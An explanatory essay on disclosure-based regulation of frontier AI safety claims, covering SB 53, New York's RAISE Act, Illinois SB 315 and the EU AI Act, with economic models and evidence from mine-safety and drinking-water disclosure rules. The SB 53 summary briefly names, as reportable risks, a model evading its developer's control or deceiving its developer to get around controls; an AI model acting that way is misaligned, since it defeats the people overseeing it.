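# Disclosure without approval as a way to regulate frontier AI safety claims

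## What disclosure without approval is, and which AI laws rely on it

Disclosure without approval is a form of regulation in which a firm must publish specified information about what it does, and faces a penalty if the information is false, but needs nobody's permission before it acts. The United States has regulated the sale of shares more or less this way since 1933, and has made factories report their toxic releases since the late 1980s. In 2025 and 2026 California, New York and Illinois passed laws that apply the same approach to the developers of the most advanced AI models. These companies must publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and may not mislead anyone about it, but they can still release a model when they choose. Such a law may make a developer act more carefully, or only choose its words more carefully. The AI laws are so new that most of the evidence on this question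 comes from fields with older disclosure rules.

American securities law provides an example of disclosure without approval. The cover of a prospectus, the document that a company gives to possible buyers of its shares, carries a notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, has neither approved nor disapproved the securities. One version of the required wording, in the federal rules printed by GPO (2012), adds that the SEC has not judged the adequacy of the prospectus and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The notice is based on section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933, reproduced in Justia's *15 U.S.C. § 77w* (2019). Under that section, the fact that a registration has taken effect does not mean that the SEC has found the company's statements true or approved the shares.

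The company does have to wait before selling its shares, though. When Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced on 26 October that it had filed for its first public sale of shares, it added that nobody could buy them until the registration became effective. During the wait, the SEC's staff can read the filing and send back questions, and the SEC can block a registration that is incomplete or untrue. It cannot block one because the business is a poor one, which is left for buyers to judge. A company that plainly discloses that it loses money and may never stop can sell its shares to anybody who wants them. The state AI laws don't require even this check of the document. A developer publishes its report on the day of release, and no official has to read it first.

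### How the approach differs from its neighbours

Disclosure without approval needs a duty to publish so that firms can't keep quiet, and liability for false statements so that they can't publish whatever sounds good. The approach is cheap and quick because firms don't need permission, but this also worries critics, since a firm that truthfully reports a dangerous product has fully complied with a pure disclosure rule.

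Under prior approval, also called licensing, a firm may not sell a product until an authority approves it. New medicines work this way in most countries. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets a binding standard written by someone else. It doesn't need permission to sell, and the authority checks only afterwards. Under voluntary reporting, a firm has no duty to publish anything. It can publish one year and stop the next, although general laws against fraud and deceptive advertising may still apply to what it does publish. Frontier AI developers in the United States worked under voluntary reporting until the end of 2025.

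No older regime matches the AI laws exactly, but three have run long enough for researchers to study their effects, and each is relevant to a different part of the approach.

Companies that sell securities to the American public must file a registration statement, then regular reports on their finances, management and risks. The Securities Act makes them liable for falsehoods in the registration statement, and both the SEC and investors who lost money can sue. This system is the best test of misstatement liability, meaning legal responsibility for a false or misleading statement whether or not the conduct behind it is illegal. But it tests that liability under favorable conditions, because private investors have a strong financial motive to read the filings and sue over them, while nobody has the same motive to read an AI developer's risk report.

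Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Plants in listed industries with at least ten employees must report each year how much of a listed chemical they released to air, water and land, if they handle more than a set amount of it. The Environmental Protection Agency puts the figures in a public database. Plants may use estimates, and the inventory doesn't limit releases, though other laws do for some chemicals. The TRI is therefore more or less a test of the duty to publish on its own. It also resembles the AI case in a way that securities filings do not, because the people at risk are mostly the plant's neighbours, who never bought anything from it.

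Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the US federal government writes binding safety standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify with a label on each vehicle that it meets them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve designs beforehand. It buys and tests some vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls. European countries instead use type approval, in which an authority tests sample vehicles and approves the design before the first sale. The American record can show how well later checks work without prior approval, but only where there is a public standard to check against.

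### Safety frameworks and system cards

AI developers make most of their disclosures in two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. It usually names some dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It also describes the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold and the safeguards the developer will have in place if it has. One common safeguard is tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can run it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

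A system card, or model card, describes one model. The developer publishes it at release, with test results, known risks and safeguards. The card is the developer's own report on whether, for that model, it kept the promises it had made in the framework.

California's legislators wrote in their Act's findings that the major developers had already made these frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The legislators set out to make an existing practice compulsory, which is less ambitious than deciding how safe a model has to be.

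### SB 53 step by step

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill stricter than SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). He signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The details below come from the statute, which the legal archive AGORA lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

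**Who is covered.** The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one) of training data, so a model with one trillion parameters would reach that threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers, but smaller ones must also publish a short report, report incidents and refrain from misleading statements. The section on civil penalties applies only to large developers, so a well-funded frontier developer with little revenue would not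 be fined for ignoring its duties under the Act.

The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in share prices and information that people can readily find elsewhere. The Act does not cover bias, bad medical advice or most fraud.

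A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework. It must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, how it decides whether to release a model or use it widely in-house, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

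By requiring developers to "comply with" their own frameworks, the Act turns commitments they chose into legal duties, which goes further than disclosure in the strict sense. Suppose that a framework commits the developer to have outside experts test whether every new model can help with biological weapons. If the developer releases a model without that test, it has broken the law, even if it admits the omission in the system card. Before 2026 it would have broken only a promise, and the most likely consequence would have been embarrassment.

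The Act does not set the level of the commitment, however. It has no minimum threshold, no list of compulsory tests, and no degree of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. If two companies built equally dangerous models, one company's framework could require it to withhold its model while the other's allowed a sale, and both would comply with the Act. A developer can also lower its commitments, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. No official has to find the justification convincing. Because the duty is heaviest for companies that promise the most, a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise promising less.

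Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the other steps it took under its framework, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may lawfully report that none did. A system card that contains all this satisfies the requirement. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

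**Internal use.** Developers often run their strongest models in-house long before releasing them, and a report published at release cannot cover that period. California therefore requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so they are disclosed only to the government, and journalists, rivals and outside researchers cannot check them.

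A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers loss of control over a model, and tampering with or theft of model weights, but only if this causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential too, but from 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary without names.

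**False statements.** The Act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The Act does not define "materially", but in ordinary legal use a fact is material if a reasonable reader would consider it when making a decision. The wording does not limit the ban to documents the Act requires, so on its face the ban also covers blog posts and interviews.

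A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This protects a company that ran a sensible test and got the wrong answer, but not one that sincerely believed the result of a careless test. It is hard to say how much protection the exception gives, because testing AI models for catastrophic risk is a new field and courts have little settled practice to help them judge what is reasonable.

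**Whistleblowers.** Because no inspectors work on site, an employee is the person most likely to expose a false claim about internal testing. The Act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but only the attorney general can enforce the rest of the Act in court.

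**Penalties.** Only the attorney general can enforce the rest of the Act, by seeking penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and 0.005 per cent for one with $20 billion in revenue. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so several false statements might lead to a much larger total penalty. It does not give the attorney general, or anyone else, the power to halt a release.

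### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an earlier version of the state's law on the condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law closely follows California's SB 53 in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the definitions, the contents of the framework, the ban on false statements and its good-faith exception are nearly word for word the same as in SB 53.

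The RAISE Act differs in enforcement. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, can write further reporting rules. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first. However, the act has no whistleblower section of its own.

The New York Act requires large developers to register, but not to get approval for their models. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons. It includes nothing about the safety of any model, and the Act gives the office no power to refuse it on safety grounds. A developer that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's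 costs.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It has the same filing requirement, 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York's law, and a slightly reduced form of California's whistleblower rules. It adds a yearly audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out as a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework, and must publish the report with redactions. As in California, nobody rules on whether the framework was strict enough. The filing duty begins on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

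The European Union's AI Act fits the definition only in part. It doesn't require approval before release, but it requires less publication and sets many more substantive requirements. Under *Article 53* in the European Commission's online text, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, and must give other information to firms that build on the model. Of this material, only a summary of the training content has to be public.

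Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider that truthfully described a grave risk and did nothing about it would break European law, but it would break California law only if it had promised something better in its own framework.

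These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under *Article 93* in the Commission's text, it can also request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request or supplies misleading information risks a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, that means up to $600 million. The Commission prefers to start with technical talks with providers and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act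 obligations*.

| Law | In force | Highest penalty | Yearly outside audit | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No | No, but developers must file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Yes | No, but developers must file a disclosure statement |
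| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but the AI Office can evaluate models | No approval beforehand; the Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers will operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else. That seems right about the content of the laws, but as of early December 2026 only California's SB 53 is in force, so any American record of compliance comes from one statute and covers less than a year. That record may also turn out to be short, because SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it and, as Cooley noted, the White House was urging Congress in March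 to override state AI laws.

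## Theory: when disclosure and liability should change conduct

The case for disclosure without approval depends on several steps. A developer knows how dangerous its model is and truthfully publishes what it knows. Someone with leverage over the company, such as a large customer or a legislator, reads the document and reacts. The company decides that acting more safely would hurt it less than that reaction, and changes its conduct. If any step fails, a law like SB 53 can generate many documents without improving safety.

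Suppose a developer learns, just before release, that its new model gives real help with biological weapons. It can delay the release to make the model safer, release the model and admit the danger, or release it and lie. If it admits the danger, it bears whatever customers, investors and officials do in response. If it lies, it risks a penalty. A company that cares only about money will pick the cheapest option. If a delay would cost $4 million, an honest admission would lose $2 million of business, and lying would cost more than $2 million in expected penalties, the company will admit the danger and release the model. A bigger penalty for lying won't change that. A fierce public reaction to honest admissions won't help much either if the expected penalty for lying is small.

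Some real managers would hold back a dangerous model whatever it cost, even without a law. SB 53 also penalizes a developer that releases a dangerous model and is honest about the danger, but only if the developer's own framework promised to hold such a model back.

### Who reads the documents, and what they can do

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) describes an "action cycle" in which a firm publishes information, readers act differently because of it, and the firm notices and adjusts. The book counts a policy as effective only if the adjustment serves the policy's purpose. In its example, shoppers read a nutrition label and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, so the label changes their behavior without reducing heart disease.

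One argument is that readers use information when it helps them get something they already want, reaches them when they are deciding, and is easy to understand. Restaurants in Los Angeles County must post a hygiene grade from A to C in the window, so people see it at the door when deciding whether to eat there. Labels on dangerous chemicals at work have had much less influence, partly because workers find it daunting to change jobs or argue with managers about which chemicals to use.

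Similar conditions apply to the firm. Managers have to notice readers' reaction and understand the reason for it, and it has to affect something they care about. A factory's owners might respond to bad publicity about toxic releases, but they would be unlikely to respond if the neighbours quietly moved away. Of the eight American policies that *Full Disclosure* examines in detail, only corporate financial reporting and the restaurant grades rated high for both readers and firms. Toxic release reporting rated low for readers and low to moderate for firms.

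A system card looks much more like the toxic release figures than like a restaurant grade. It is long and technical, and the danger it describes falls mostly on people who have no dealings with the developer. A company that buys an AI model to answer customer emails is no safer from a terrorist's virus if it buys from a more careful developer, so it has little selfish reason to switch. A simple letter grade for AI models might not help either. *Full Disclosure* argues that such grades work when experts agree on what to measure, but can confuse people when knowledge is changing fast, as it is in AI testing.

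The cycle for AI therefore depends on intermediaries, such as researchers, journalists, insurers and legislators, who can read a system card and put pressure on the developer that published it. Environmental groups did this with the toxic release data and built websites that people could search by factory or zip code. But journalists often misread the data by treating pounds of chemicals as a ranking of danger to health, which encouraged companies to reduce pounds rather than exposure or toxicity. AI developers could likewise end up improving whichever test score reporters compare.

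Whether disclosure changes conduct also depends on timing. After a series of deadly rollover accidents, Congress could not agree on how to require safer vehicle designs, and in November 2000 it voted to give car buyers rollover ratings instead. The hope, according to *Governance by Transparency*, was that buyers would choose safer cars, which would put pressure on manufacturers. But car makers could not respond quickly, since a new design often takes three or four years. AI developers can respond faster, because they can add a safeguard to a model on their own servers within days. But the system card comes out on release day, after they have decided to release the model. If they have let people download the model's weights, they can't take those back, so an outside reaction can influence only the next model.

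Disclosure can change a company's conduct even if no outsider reads the report. Managers may act early because they expect a reaction, and some learn things from their own reports. When the law made chief executives sign their companies' toxic release reports, some said that they had looked at the total for the first time. Learning of this kind may be the most promising way for disclosure to change conduct in AI, where outside readers are few, but it works only on managers who can be embarrassed or worried by what they read.

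### When silence gives a firm away

Economists have argued that a duty to publish may be unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that under certain conditions firms will voluntarily reveal even bad news, because customers assume the worst about firms that keep quiet. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose that five firms sell similar products whose expected harm to a customer is $0, $100, $200, $300 and $400. Customers know the five figures but not which firm has which. Each firm knows its own figure and can prove it. If all of them keep quiet, customers assume the average, $200. The two safest firms then gain by publishing, since their figures are lower. Customers now know that the silent firms have figures of $200, $300 and $400, and assume the new average, $300. So the $200 firm publishes, which raises the assumed figure to $350, and the $300 firm publishes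 as well. Only the most dangerous firm is still silent, and customers can infer that its figure is $400.

This happens only if customers know that every firm has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some firms can benefit from staying silent when outsiders can't tell whether they have anything to reveal. If the example also includes five firms that have never tested their products and whose average harm is $200, the three safest tested firms still publish. The silent group is now the five untested firms and the two most dangerous tested ones, with an average harm of $243. The tested firms with harms of $300 and $400 both do better by staying silent than by publishing, because customers think they are safer than they are. Customers also think the untested firms are more dangerous, on average, than they are.

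The second version is closer to AI. If a system card doesn't cover whether a model can help with a certain kind of cyberattack, a reader can't tell whether the developer found something bad or never looked. California's legislators found that developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent, as one would expect if unravelling had stopped partway. A simpler possible explanation is that unravelling needs customers who punish silence, and most of an AI model's customers, like the buyer of the email system, would not bear the harm.

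A duty to disclose solves the problem in the example if the state can enforce it. The two dangerous firms have to publish, and customers correctly assume $200 for any firm that publishes nothing. But the example sets in advance which firms have tested.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010) models firms that choose whether to pay for a test that reveals their product's true risk. Customers pay less for a product they think is dangerous. Under a duty to disclose, a firm that tests must publish the result, good or bad. Without the duty, it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, and customers can't distinguish a firm that withholds a bad result from one that never tested.

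The same ten firms can show how much this matters. Suppose that a firm's profit depends on the harm its customers expect, as follows. (The figures come from a straight-line demand curve.)

| Harm that customers expect | Firm's profit |
|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 |
| $100 | $810,000 |
| $200 | $640,000 |
| $300 | $490,000 |
| $400 | $360,000 |

Under a duty to disclose, a firm that tests is equally likely to end up in any row, so it earns $660,000 on average. A firm that doesn't test earns $640,000, because customers assume a harm of $200. Testing is worth $20,000 to the firm because it can set a better price once everybody knows the risk.

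Without the duty, a silent firm earns about $573,000, because customers assume a harm of $243. A firm that tests will publish if its result falls in one of the first three rows and otherwise stay silent, which earns it about $719,000 on average. Testing is therefore worth about $146,000, more than seven times its value under the duty. The increase comes partly from being able to hide bad news and partly from avoiding customers' suspicion of silent firms. A firm whose test would cost $50,000 will run it only if disclosure is voluntary.

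A duty to disclose therefore makes firms that have tested reveal more, but it may also lead fewer firms to test. Polinsky and Shavell prove that society can be better off with or without the duty, and say they could find no simple rule for when each is better. They also show that, with this kind of demand curve, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth twice as much to society as to the firm. In this example, it is worth $40,000 to society and $20,000 to the firm, so the firm would skip a $30,000 test that was worth doing. Without the duty, a firm might instead spend too much on the test, such as $100,000.

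Losing tests would do more harm in AI than in this model, for two reasons. Tests in the model only help customers decide whether to buy, but AI developers also use them to decide which safeguards an AI system needs. AI can also harm people who aren't customers and so can't protect themselves by refusing to buy, a risk the model leaves out. However, developers would still have some reasons to test under a disclosure law, since they want to know what their products can do and don't want to cause a disaster. The theory predicts the direction of the effect on testing but not its size.

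A duty to test would remove the problem if officials knew which tests to require, but Polinsky and Shavell point out that officials know only some of them. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. A list of compulsory AI tests would have similar gaps and go out of date faster than a rule about brakes.

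A middle way is to require firms to report a specified quantity whether or not they already know it. The toxic release law did this. According to *Full Disclosure*, companies had to set up systems to track and add up their releases, often for the first time. SB 53 does this only in part, because each developer chooses its own tests and can leave a test out of the next version of its framework if it fears the result.

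Skipping the test would also be legally safer than hiding the result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes discover what a firm knows, since it can demand documents and make people testify under oath. The state could find a hidden result through emails, files and employees who remember it, but it would find very little if nobody had run the test.

### When a false statement pays

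Now take a developer that has run the test and got a bad result. As *Full Disclosure* puts it in economic terms, firms weigh the cost of false reporting by the likelihood that somebody catches them. If *d* is the probability that a false statement leads to punishment, *S* the total sanction and *G* what the firm gains by the lie, then lying does not pay when

*d* × *S* > *G*.

A company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million takes in about $1.37 million a day, so the Act's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue. Suppose telling the truth about a new model would delay its release by 30 days, and the model would raise the company's revenue by a tenth. Lying would then bring the company about $4.1 million in extra revenue. One maximum penalty can't deter this lie even if the state is certain to discover and punish it.

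The result depends heavily on what goes into *S*. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court could treat a false system card as one violation, or it could count each false sentence or each day the card stayed online. The company may also lose customers who no longer trust it. The table below gives the probability of punishment above which lying is unprofitable. The second company has $20 billion in revenue and would gain the same share of it as the first, about $164 million.

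| Total sanction | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum penalty | Lie always pays | Lie always pays |
| Ten maximum penalties | 41% | Lie always pays |
| Ninety maximum penalties, one for each day of three months | 5% | Lie always pays |
| One maximum penalty and the loss of 5% of a year's revenue | 16% | 16% |

These figures treat revenue as profit, which exaggerates both the gain from lying and the loss of business. Even so, the table shows a weakness of a fixed penalty. With separate counting, the penalty can seriously threaten a company near the threshold, but hardly one forty times as large. Lost business grows with the company, so it has to provide most of the deterrence for the largest developers. But customers who don't bear the harm may not leave over a false statement about it, which is again the weak link in the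 action cycle.

Nobody knows *d* for AI developers, but it is the product of three probabilities: that somebody notices the statement is false, that the attorney general then brings a case, and that a court rejects the defence that the developer spoke reasonably and in good faith. If each of these has an even chance, *d* is 12.5 per cent, and the lie in the last row of the table is still profitable. Whistleblower protection and outside audits matter so much in this kind of law because they make it more likely that somebody notices a false statement, and a legislature can add them without changing the penalty.

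A company can avoid a sanction for lying, however large, by acting safely, but also by admitting the danger or by writing sentences too vague to be false. Heavy liability for specific statements may even make system cards less informative, if lawyers remove any number that could turn out to be wrong.

### When regulation works better than liability

The law can also make a company pay for the harm it causes, whatever it said beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares this kind of liability with rules for how firms must behave. He names four considerations: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether anybody would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

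In the formal version of the argument, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, starts from what would be best for society. If a firm spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), and the harm would be *h*, then the best level of care makes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* as small as possible. But a firm can't pay more than its assets, *y*, and victims sue only with probability *q*. So it minimizes

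*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

Suppose that a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that might contribute to a $50 billion disaster, and that the victims would sue successfully in 60 per cent of cases. The developer will take care as if the disaster would cost $3 billion. If $100 million of extra safeguards would cut the probability of the disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, they would save society $250 million on average and be worth buying. But they would save the developer only $15 million, so it doesn't buy them. A disaster ten times as large would give it no more reason to buy them, because it still couldn't lose more than $5 billion.

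Regulation avoids this problem, since a firm has to meet the standard before any accident happens. Shavell assumes, however, that officials know only the average risk and have to set one standard for everybody. Firms with unusually safe products then spend too much on care, and those with unusually dangerous products spend too little. Combining regulation with liability is often best. Officials can set a lower standard than they would under regulation alone, and the threat of liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But when victims are unlikely to sue or the firm's assets are very small compared with the harm, liability doesn't lead any firm to exceed the standard, and regulation alone works just as well.

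For the catastrophes that SB 53 covers, most of these considerations favor regulation. The harm could be many times a developer's assets, although the largest companies could pay for disasters near the Act's threshold of $1 billion in property damage. Victims might find it hard to prove that a particular model helped an attacker, especially if the attacker used several. Running costs don't clearly favor either approach. Courts cost little until there is an accident, whereas a regulator needs staff every year, but so few companies build frontier models that a regulator could examine each one closely.

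The strongest argument against setting standards by regulation is that developers know far more than officials about their own models, so a regulator that set a standard today might choose badly. But Shavell extends his model to cases where officials know something about the risk that firms do not, and shows that regulation can then correct firms that underestimate it. In AI, for example, officials might have secret intelligence about who is trying to build a biological weapon.

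SB 53 sets no standard of safety, and its penalties don't depend on the harm. It can still support both safety standards and liability, because officials can use frameworks and system cards to see what a sensible standard might look like, and victims' lawyers can use them as a record of what a developer knew. Its penalties also have an advantage over liability for harm, because the state can collect them before a disaster, while the company still has money. In the example, a 1 per cent chance of a $50 billion disaster is an expected harm of $500 million. A developer with $5 billion could pay $500 million in advance, but it couldn't pay $50 billion after the disaster. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, a five-hundredth of the expected harm.

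## Natural experiments: firms that had to disclose compared with firms that did not

Theory can't settle whether a duty to publish makes firms act more safely, but many laws have imposed such duties, and researchers have studied what firms did next. Comparing firms before and after a law can mislead, because mines may get safer through better machines, and power plants may get cleaner because gas gets cheaper. Researchers therefore look for a law that covered some firms but not similar ones, and compare how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that mines under a new rule go from 10 injuries a year to 7, while mines outside it go from 12 to 10. The first group improved by 3 and the second by 2, so the rule's estimated effect is 1 fewer injury a year, a tenth of the covered mines' starting figure. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed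 by the same amount without the rule, though they can start at different levels. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the law. They can also run a placebo test, in which they pretend the law began some years earlier and see whether the method shows a false effect.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

The closest test for AI is a disclosure rule for American mines, because it concerns physical safety and doesn't require any change in how mines are run. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their quarterly and annual financial reports. If an inspector issues an "imminent danger order" for an especially serious hazard, the company must also file a separate notice, called an 8-K. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal inspectorate,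 already published these records on its website, so the rule only put them where investors would see them.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines. After the Dodd-Frank disclosure rule, the SEC-registered companies' mines had about 11 per cent fewer safety citations and 13 per cent fewer injuries than expected from the comparison, according to Chicago Booth's own summary, *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. The securities lawyer Karen Woody explains in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the study covered 151 registered owners and counted citations per hour of inspection, so a mine doesn't look worse just because inspectors spend more time there. An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation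 Solve Social Problems?*, gave similar estimates of about 10 per cent for both reductions.

A citation is an inspector's finding that a mine broke a safety rule, so a company can't reduce the number by choosing its words more carefully. AI developers have no equivalent inspector. The injury figures are weaker evidence than the citations because mine operators report injuries to the inspectorate themselves, and some of the decline could be a decline in reporting. Still, the two figures fell by similar amounts.

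Christensen and colleagues think managers reacted to the reprinting of public information because it made investors more aware of that information. When a company reported an imminent danger order in an 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the inspectorate's website, and funds for socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly. The median share price reaction was also worse by 1.4 percentage points, or $14 million for a company worth $1 billion. The earlier draft measured an average loss of 0.39 per cent after such an order, so the size of the price reaction is much less certain than the change in citations.

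By contrast, *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen et al., 2020) found that share prices didn't respond to coal companies' periodic safety disclosures or, in most cases, to accidents that killed one person. Both results can be right, since an 8-K, unlike a quarterly table of citations, is sudden news of a serious danger. If so, investors' reactions can explain only part of the safety improvement. Managers may also have disliked seeing their mines' violations in a document that they sign and that their bankers read.

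Publicity can also change firms' behavior through people who are not shareholders. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, a review by Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2019), describes a study of a US agency's press releases naming employers that had broken workplace safety rules. Firms near local newspapers that received the releases complied better afterwards and had fewer injuries.

The biggest doubt about the mine study concerns its timing. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a mine in West Virginia owned by a listed company. Difference-in-differences removes the disaster's effect only if it was the same for listed and unlisted owners, and more reporters and investors were watching the listed ones. According to *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, accident rates at underground coal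 mines fall by 18 to 80 per cent in the second year after a disaster in the same state. Even a somewhat stronger reaction from listed companies could therefore account for a good part of the 13 per cent.

The improvement came with a 0.9 per cent fall in labor productivity compared with mines outside the rule. Woody objects that the rule can't make mining as a whole safe because it burdens some companies and exempts others. Miners who work for unlisted owners get no benefit from it.

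### Drinking water reports

A much larger study covers almost every community water utility in the United States. In 1996, Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to require these utilities to produce a yearly report for their customers, listing any violations of federal water standards. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998. A utility's size determined how it had to deliver its report.

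| People served | Utilities in the national study | Required delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | 25,847 | On request |
| 501 to 9,999 | 16,906 | In a public place, such as a local newspaper |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 3,732 | By mail |
| 100,000 or more | 415 | By mail and online |

*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 utilities in Massachusetts and found that those that had to mail their reports reduced violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 per cent, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules. These effects are among the largest in this literature, but they come from one state with few large utilities.

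The national follow-up is more convincing. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) followed 46,900 utilities from 1990 to 2001. It paired each utility that had to publish with a smaller one that didn't, in the same region, with the same types of ownership and water source and a similar record of violations. After the rule, the larger utilities averaged 0.023 fewer health-based violations a year than before, while the smaller ones averaged about 0.016 more. The difference is 0.039 violations, about a third of the larger group's average of 0.119.
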